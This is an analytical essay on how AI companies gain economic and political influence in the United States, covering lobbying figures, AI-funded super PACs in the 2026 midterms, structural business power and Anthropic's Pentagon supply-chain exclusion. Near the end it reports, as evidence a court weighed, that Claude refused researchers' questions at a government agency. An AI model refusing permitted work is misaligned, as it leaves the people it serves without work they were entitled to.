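If the first of these is common enough, the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, should fall. It has fallen in the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But the decline started around 2000, more than two decades before ChatGPT, and economists have attributed it to cheaper machinery, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms.

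AI companies are still too small to explain much of the fall in the labour share. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, equal to less than 0.4% of US GDP. If every dollar of that revenue replaced a dollar of American wages, the labour share would fall by half a percentage point or less. The effect could be larger, because a firm might pay $1 for AI, save $3 in wages and keep the difference as profit. It could also be smaller, because some customers are abroad and some use AI for work that nobody did before.

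The evidence of an effect is stronger for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found a 13% relative decline in employment for this group since generative AI came into wide use, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In an August 2026 update, they found employment in the young group 19% below that of its peers, but no widespread displacement of workers.

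Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company should not explain the gap, but other causes remain possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. If they responded mainly by hiring fewer junior programmers, the data would look much the same as if AI had replaced those programmers.

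Two other studies found little sign that AI had affected the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the American labour market had shown no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. Both studies looked for broad changes, so they could easily have missed a problem confined to people in their early twenties. They also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do longer tasks without help.

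Even if AI caused the whole gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, the labour share would barely change, because people aged 22 to 25 receive only a small part of all wages. A large shift of income from labour to capital would require AI to also reduce the pay or employment of older, better-paid workers.

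## Lobbying, election spending and the public's reaction

From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying the federal government, about 12 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue. Two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on the midterm elections that November. One wanted light federal regulation of AI and got most of its money from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other wanted stricter rules and got much of its money from Anthropic.

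### What the law makes public

A company that wants to influence Congress can pay lobbyists to talk to legislators or pay for advertisements that help decide who gets elected. Companies can't give money directly to federal candidates, but since two court decisions in 2010, companies and individuals have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs that don't coordinate their spending with candidates.

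| Step | What the public can find out | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays lobbyists | Total for each quarter, the lobbyists' names, the topics | Which legislators they met and what they asked for |
| A donor gives to a super PAC | Name, date and amount, for gifts above $200 | The original source, if the donor is itself a nonprofit |
| A super PAC buys advertisements | The cost and the candidate it supports or opposes | Whether the advertisements changed any votes |
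| A nonprofit runs "issue ads" about a policy | Some spending, often much later | The donors |
| A legislator responds | Bills and votes | Bills the legislator decided not to introduce |

U.S. lobbying disclosure rules have gaps. Under the House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), people count as lobbyists for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying. Suppose a law firm has one lawyer who talks to legislators but spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, and another who spends 25% but never talks to them. The firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays. The usual definition of lobbying also excludes campaigns that urge the public to contact Congress.

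A lobbying filing lists topics but not necessarily the company's position on them. Anthropic's report for the third quarter of 2026 listed export controls and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity costs, among other topics. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that readers need the company's public statements to learn which side it took.

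Lobbying of state governments is even harder to track. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, cites an analysis of one company's disclosures in which 25 of 48 states did not reveal the amounts. ICCR also complains that Nvidia lists the trade associations it supports but does not disclose how much of its payments to them goes to lobbying.

### Lobbying since 2023

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars.

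| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 in Q3 | about 24.3 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google/Alphabet | 3.0 in Q3 | about 14.9 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | usually above 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 in Q3 | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
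| OpenAI | about 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Most of the annual totals for 2025 come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. The approximate figures are calculated from the yearly changes and running totals in that analysis. Sources disagree about the small amount OpenAI spent in 2023, which the Financial Times put at $380,000, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The table's figures for Google and Microsoft in the latest quarter are only the usual levels reported in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Google's totals are not fully comparable across periods because some include other parts of Alphabet.

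The older companies still spend the most on lobbying, but their budgets have grown slowly, while Nvidia's spending rose almost eightfold between 2024 and 2025. Investors are also spending more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI companies, spent $120,000 in the third quarter of 2023, when it first registered to lobby. Axios (2025) reported that the firm spent $790,000 in the second quarter of 2025.

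The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress (Issue One, 2026). In the previous quarter, 30 of their lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six, which suggests that the companies have some interests in common even though they compete for customers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group that investigates the federal government. But the companies' own reports add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. The tax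 definition includes some state lobbying and public campaigns, so Nvidia's figure shouldn't be compared too closely with the others, but this doesn't explain why the same three reports would add up to two different totals.

Double counting is a more likely cause. A company's own report must include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms also file reports. If a company spends $1.5 million on its own staff and $500,000 on an outside firm, it reports $2 million and the firm reports $500,000. Adding the two reports gives $2.5 million. Figures for Nvidia fit this explanation. Infobae gives $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, but the company's three quarterly reports total about $4.7 million. POGO's method is not clear enough to confirm this, but $5.8 million is the safer total.

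Either total is tiny compared with the companies' revenue. For every $1,000 of revenue in the third quarter, OpenAI spent about 15 cents on lobbying, Meta spent 9 cents, and Nvidia spent about 2 cents, estimated from its revenue for the quarter that ended in July. Meta had the largest lobbying budget of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

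In the earlier model of the influence loop, the gain depends on the share of extra profit that a company spends on influence. Meta is the easiest company to check because it makes a large profit. Excluding a large legal charge, Meta (2026) reported operating income of $22.9 billion for the quarter, and its lobbying spending was 0.026% of that. Even if every lobbying dollar had returned $220, the highest of the estimates discussed earlier, and Meta spent the same share of any extra profit on lobbying, the loop gain would be only about 0.06, which is too low for lobbying alone to make the loop grow.

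Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, part of the network that favours regulation, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Together, its election and lobbying spending comes to roughly $1.40 for every $1,000 of its revenue over those months.

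### The rival networks

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants Congress to set a national framework for AI in place of different rules in each state. This policy relies on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state laws. The group's main super PAC funds two others, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors.

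The attempt to work with both parties annoyed the White House. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* cites an NBC News report in which a person familiar with President Trump's thinking called the attempt a slap in the face. Companies that depend on an administration's goodwill take a risk when they help its opponents, even if they are rich.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic donated money, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave some of his own.

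Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes it as partly an effort to counter state AI regulation. State candidates generally report to state agencies instead of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects reports on federal campaigns. A count based on FEC records can therefore miss money spent on the state legislators who write most American AI laws.

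The amounts pledged to, donated to and spent by Leading the Future differ by tens of millions of dollars, though press reports often conflate such figures.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Support reported by December 2025, before any substantial FEC filing |
| $125 million | Money raised in the second half of 2025, by the network's own account |
| $50.3 million | Money the main super PAC reported to the FEC for that period |
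| $140 million | Total commitments the network announced |
| At least $54 million | Spending by the whole network in the 2026 elections |
| $27.4 million | Spending on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates |

In December 2025, Popular Information reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $50 million and Brockman another $50 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) puts each amount at $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together. These gifts account for nearly all of the $50.3 million in the FEC filing, so the earlier reports probably included money that had been promised but not yet paid.

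The network's own figure of $125 million probably includes money that donors had promised but not paid. Some of the money may also have gone through the nonprofit, whose finances are less visible. The network had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, so if it had received the full $125 million, it had already spent $55 million. But it had only begun advertising for candidates in December, and almost a year later Bloomberg put its election spending at about the same amount, at least $54 million.

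Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report much larger totals for the same people, with $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans. These totals appear to cover all their giving in the election cycle, most of it to Republicans, not just their donations to Leading the Future.

The two networks spent at least $54 million and $63 million in total, which is also more than they spent directly on candidates. An analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, which HR NEWS summarises, found that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Direct spending leaves out other costs, such as the $3 million that Public First transferred to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress.

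### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The first attack ad, in December 2025, accused Bores of giving power over AI to "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and of costing New York jobs. It also linked him to groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, a claim Popular Information judged inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, some of whose organisations Bankman-Fried had once supported.

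Think Big spent over $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. He lost in June.

His supporters in the AI industry spent almost twice as much as his opponents there, although many accounts treat the race as proof that AI money can end a career. The attacks may have cost him the nomination. He may also have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and he may even have done better than he would have if neither network had got involved. Only polls taken before and after each burst of advertising, or a comparison with similar voters who did not see it, could separate these possibilities. Subtracting one side's spending from the other's would not show the net effect, because a negative advertisement may have most of its effect in the first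 few million dollars, before viewers tire of it.

### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won.

If 40 of the 48 candidates were in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and the other eight had even chances, an average of 42 would win even if Leading the Future spent nothing. The real odds are unknown, but the network did back many candidates in safe seats, so it could have had a high win rate even if its spending had no effect. Public First could have a lower win rate and still have changed more results if it chose closer races.

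A primary in a safe seat is a partial exception, because whoever wins it will almost certainly go to Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, suggests that Leading the Future chose primaries for this sort of reason, because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. Public First had a similar opportunity in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who helps lead House Democrats' commission on AI and narrowly survived a primary challenge.

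Leading the Future's riskier choices in November went badly. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC close to the network, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. American Mission also supported the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

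These losses don't measure the effect of the money either. Democrats did well across the country, including in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent about $224 million to help Republicans. Several Republicans supported by Public First also lost. The swing against Republicans probably explains much of what happened to candidates on both sides of the AI debate. Flint also faced over $1 million in opposition spending from Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI companies.

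Candidates who win also don't necessarily do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the donors opposed. Another of its main beneficiaries, Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, called for federal "guardrails".

### Advertisements that leave out AI

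The network's first positive advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer seeking the Republican nomination for a House seat. The advertisement didn't mention AI and presented him as a "Trump Conservative" who would promote American technology investment and defeat China.

A super PAC can campaign for a candidate on whatever matters to voters, without persuading them of its own policy. For Republican primary voters in Texas, loyalty to Trump is a better subject than rules for AI developers, especially when many voters distrust the technology. The candidate will still know who paid, which is useful to the donors, but such a victory doesn't show whether voters share the donors' views on AI.

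Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and hired Fairshake's former spokesman, Josh Vlasto, as one of its leaders. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in the Democratic contest for a California Senate seat. It also spent about $40 million through an affiliate to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Both candidates lost. The advertisements were mostly about issues other than cryptocurrency. The following year Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

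Fairshake's reputation may be partly due to good timing. Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, so Brown might have lost without any crypto money. In 2026 Fairshake spent $166 million, roughly three times as much as Leading the Future, and did badly. Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning on voters' worries about data centres.

AI money also faces more organised opposition than crypto money did. Voters may not care much about stablecoins, but they notice a data centre near their home or a higher electricity bill. Fairshake had no rival comparable to Public First, which outspent Leading the Future by at least one published count. Public First's spending contradicts the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, made to POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

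Rivalry between AI companies may therefore give the public some protection, because one company can pay to expose or oppose another's political spending. This protection is limited because both networks promote AI, and neither has much reason to fund a campaign against a rule that would enrich the whole industry. Anthropic may also gain commercially from some of the regulation it supports, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a small one. We can't tell from its donations how far it acts out of concern for safety and how far out of self-interest.

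### What the public wanted

Most Americans wanted more regulation before the campaign began. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported that November that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

Support for a pause depends on what would be paused. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they could show it was safe, or should never build it. The question was about a future technology, so people could agree without giving up anything they already used, and the result isn't evidence that 64% would support turning off ChatGPT.

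Data centres made general unease about AI a local political issue. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development. HR NEWS attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract dangers. The backlash makes it harder for companies to argue that only experts or pessimists worry about AI, but politicians can satisfy people who want lower bills without regulating AI models.

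By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. In other exit polling, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In earlier polls, voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. Both results can be true, because a voter can call AI a major factor while caring more about prices. Asking about data centres may also have brought electricity costs to mind. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that AI decided many votes.

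People inside the industry also pushed back. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees criticised Brockman's support for Leading the Future. In September he withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to the network, having already given it the same amount. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again.

OpenAI's employees had influence because the company needs them. Skilled AI researchers can move to a competitor, so even OpenAI's president has a reason to listen when they object to how he spends his own money. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of implicit control as AI replaces them. If AI systems did most of OpenAI's research, its president could more easily ignore a similar protest.

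The withdrawal probably did little to limit the 2026 campaign, because Leading the Future spent far less than the $140 million it had announced. But it showed other wealthy people in the industry that they could lose goodwill at work by making a political donation.

### Did the money fail, or did it frighten legislators?

There is a good case that the spending failed, because it did not stop the public turning against AI or save the network's candidates in close races. Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major state AI laws, won seats in Congress, which shows other legislators that regulating AI need not end their careers. The attack on Bores also encouraged AI safety advocates to organise and give more. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters far more than the industry's money.

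But election spending can deter legislators even when it doesn't win elections. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate legislators into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. If, for example, its $8 million campaign against Bores persuaded 20 legislators elsewhere to drop or weaken a bill, that would cost $400,000 per legislator, and the effect wouldn't show up in election results.

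The money that Leading the Future did not spend could matter for the same reason. If donors paid in most of the $140 million, the network still has tens of millions of dollars to use against legislators in 2028, when it says it will campaign again. The threat is weaker if much of the total was only pledged.

Deterrence is hard to test because legislators rarely admit that they were scared. Researchers could compare politicians who expect a serious primary challenge with similar colleagues who don't. If Bores's defeat scared them, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI safety bills after June 2026, or accepted weaker versions. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that was sitting in 2026, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Legislators were therefore not completely silent, but they can introduce a bill without intending to fight for it.

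The evidence suggests that the money failed in general elections. Whether it failed in primaries is still unclear, because few people vote in them and a well-funded attack can do more damage. To block regulation, the threat of such attacks would also need to deter only a minority of Congress. As Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can stop it.

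## Influence through the state's dependence on AI companies

Senators who don't fear a super PAC may still hesitate to regulate AI companies because they worry about harming the economy. Charles Lindblom based his theory of business power on this kind of worry in *Politics and Markets* (1977).

### Why business need not ask

In a market economy, companies decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. A government can forbid an investment, but it can't easily order a private company to make one. Voters tend to blame the government when jobs disappear, so officials who want to keep their own jobs consider what would make companies willing to invest, often before any lobbyist contacts them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

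A review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books contrasts his theory with two others. Some writers, such as the sociologist C. Wright Mills, pointed to the overlap between the people who ran the government and the people who ran companies. Others treated business as one interest group among many, like unions or churches. Lindblom's explanation works even if officials and executives have never met. It also distinguishes business from a group such as a church, whose closure does not cause a recession. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the theory to Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg, where the social democratic government had no obvious reason to favour a billionaire.

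Critics have replied that governments need the cooperation of many people besides investors, such as nurses, who also stop work if the pay is too low. They add that politicians can encourage investment with subsidies and public contracts, and that growth depends on more than one industry's decisions. Structural power is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much a country would lose if the companies stopped investing and whether anyone would take their place.

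Structural power also changes the earlier model of the influence loop, in which the gain was a × r, the share of extra profit spent on influence times the return on that spending. Officials who protect a company unasked bring it a return on no spending at all. The gain then becomes

g = a × r + s

where s is the extra profit a company receives, for each extra dollar it already makes, because officials anticipate its needs. For Meta, the lobbying term came to at most about 0.06, so if its loop is growing, most of the gain has to come from elsewhere. Nobody has measured s, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. An official who drops a tax because it might frighten investors looks just like one who never wanted the tax.

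### How much American growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's share of American economic growth range from almost nothing to 92%. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen explain in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Economists therefore have to choose which kinds of spending to count. Knightley (2026) points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that the broadest category includes photocopiers and medical instruments. Even a narrow category includes ordinary office computers.

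Imports make a bigger difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. Imported parts make up about 75% of the cost of a data centre, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million.

The table compares estimates that treat imports differently. Knightley cites the highest estimate, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, and TechRadar reports the lowest, by Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve economists' figures, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) covers the most recent quarter.

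| Estimate by | Period | Contribution to growth before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | – |
| Hatzius | 2025 | – | "basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | about 1.2 points | 0.73 of 2.1 points (35%) |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% to 50% | 36% |
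| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | – | close to zero |

The quarterly figures swing because companies import equipment unevenly. The effect is clearer over a full year, and Knightley estimates that it accounts for about a third of growth.

Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) calculated that AI imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. The newspaper was wrong to conclude that AI investment was holding the economy back. An imported chip is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it leaves GDP roughly unchanged.

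The figure after imports is more relevant to Lindblom's argument, because much of the business lost if American companies cancelled their data centres would be Asian. Even this figure may overstate the damage, because AI competes with other industries for money, builders and electricity. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row. Some of it might recover if AI spending stopped. The columnist Greg Ip similarly suggests in *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* (2026) that an AI investment bust might not hurt so much.

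But politicians act on what they believe, and large spending figures can make an industry seem too important to upset, even if most of the money goes abroad. Ip also reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by the five largest data-centre operators will reach 3.3% of GDP in 2027, more than projected spending on national defence. Local politicians may care more about construction, and Knightley finds that data centres and power generation were the only areas where construction spending was growing. A company has most leverage over local politicians before it builds, because it can still choose another state. After that it can't move the data centre, though it can still threaten not to expand.

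### Share prices, pensions and taxes

A fall in share prices could do more harm than a pause in building. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and mid-2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 90%, and households' financial assets grew from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. Knightley assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and he spreads the resulting $500 billion over the whole period, which comes to $144 billion a year. Economists usually count the extra spending in every year that the wealth lasts, which would give about $500 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP. Both figures are based on attributing the entire rise in wealth to AI, though some of it would have happened anyway.

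In a 2026 study cited in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, Bigot and Espic estimate that increased wealth accounted for about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025. Consumer spending is roughly two-thirds of the economy, so this added about two-thirds of a percentage point to GDP growth.

The richest fifth of households by income own 72% of the country's wealth, and the poorest three-fifths own 15%. The people with the most to lose from a fall in AI shares are therefore also the most likely to donate to politicians. Pension funds give less wealthy people a stake in AI shares too. A teacher whose fund tracks the S&P 500 owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft without having chosen them, and may object to a policy that cuts their value.

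This dependence gives officials little control over what happens to the industry. Investors' doubts were enough to start the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026. Politicians gain less by sparing the industry if a crash may come anyway, although none of them wants to set it off.

The government also collects tax on the AI boom. AI developers with no taxable profit owe no corporate income tax, but the government can collect more from their shareholders. If an Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares and paid the top federal rate on long-term gains, 23.8%, the tax would be about $67 million. Nvidia and the large cloud companies make profits that the government can tax. A government that plans its budget around this revenue has a reason to keep share prices high.

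### The armed forces and the race with China

The armed forces need AI companies' products. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It now earns that much in little more than a day, so the Pentagon matters less to it as a customer than it did then. Claude, however, may have become harder for the Pentagon to replace. When the department decided in March 2026 to remove Claude, it set a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months later, to end all its Anthropic-related work. That is a long time to replace software, but the Pentagon evidently thought it could be done.

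Civilian departments have their own reasons to want AI companies to succeed. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), compares AI to semiconductors, power networks, defence procurement and social media, "all at the same time". A company in trouble with one department may therefore find support in another. For example, a trade official may worry about its exports while an energy official wants its data centres.

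A company can persuade officials who care little about growth by warning that a rule would slow it down and let China overtake the United States. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) write in *The Digital Gorilla* that governments are now loosening AI rules in the name of competitiveness. They cite a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, citing the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, point out that the argument about China often rests on an assumption that the United States would build better values into its systems than China would.

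Such a warning is hard to check, because nobody can observe what China would have done under stricter American rules. But the argument can also be used against the companies, because an official who regards AI as a strategic weapon has a good reason to control who may buy it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

### Dependence on what the companies know

Officials often need a company's help to understand what they are supposed to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to experts, who often work for the dominant technology companies and have an interest in the answer. A developer knows what data went into its model, which tests the model failed and what the next one will probably be able to do. Anthropic publishes long reports called system cards with its models, but it largely decides what goes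 into them.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 experts about how AI companies might capture American policy. The table shows how many interviews identified each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems officials consider |
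| Advocacy | 13 | Arguing for or against particular policies |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials and the public learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Winning deference through prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

Agenda-setting comes before advocacy, and Kang's lobbying estimates mostly do not capture it. Companies' influence on academic research is also easy to overlook. A researcher who needs a company's money, computing power or access to its models may avoid questions the company would dislike, even if no one asks her to.

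The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that gave some goals too much weight over others. The figures show how many interviews raised a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Wei and colleagues published their study before the large AI super PACs emerged and before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

People who move between AI companies and government can also carry influence with them. An engineer who leaves an AI company for a regulator brings badly needed knowledge, but perhaps also her old employer's view of which dangers matter. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonize potential employers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was looking for candidates for the government's AI advisory committee in July 2026, and would have faced the same difficulty, because many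 of the best-informed candidates work in the industry. But governments can also find expertise outside the industry. Amba Kak, one of the AI Now Institute's directors, advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, under President Biden.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles published around large international AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

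This is better evidence than interviews that companies try to exert influence. But news about international summits contains a lot of speeches, so the method probably picks up attempts to shape debate more often than private meetings or research grants. It also can't show how often an attempt changed policy. Both studies, using different methods, found that much of the industry's influence lies in deciding what a debate is about.

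### Amodei's warning

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that AI's contribution to American growth was tying AI companies' financial interests to the government's political interests. He thought this made the companies reluctant to criticise the government, and the government more opposed to regulating AI. He also called for progressive taxation, according to Fortune (2026), and for the winners of the AI boom to "give away both their wealth and their power", in a passage reproduced by the blog cyanbane. The next month he told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, which he said had happened almost by accident (Fortune, 2026).

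He has a large financial stake in the boom he describes, which has made his shares worth billions of dollars. Quartz called the essay a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Regulation could also benefit Anthropic commercially, and a reputation for caution may attract customers. His call for higher taxes is more credible, because he would have to pay them. It is less clear what giving away power would mean for him, because the founders' special shares would let him donate most of his fortune and keep his part in controlling Anthropic.

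### What the state can do to a company

A company that refuses the government's terms risks losing government work, as Anthropic found. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026, after talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. These laws let the Pentagon exclude the company's products from its contracts, including work done by other contractors.

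Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. In August a federal court in California ruled that the first law did not apply and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The difference between the laws mattered a great deal. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person".

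On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the second law by two votes to one. The government had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and did not require the government to show hostile intent. The court also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's public statements. The two courts considered the same basic facts. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

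Anthropic kept growing despite the exclusion, but defence contractors may have been discouraged from using Claude. Other AI companies could also see that they might be excluded if they refused a contract term.

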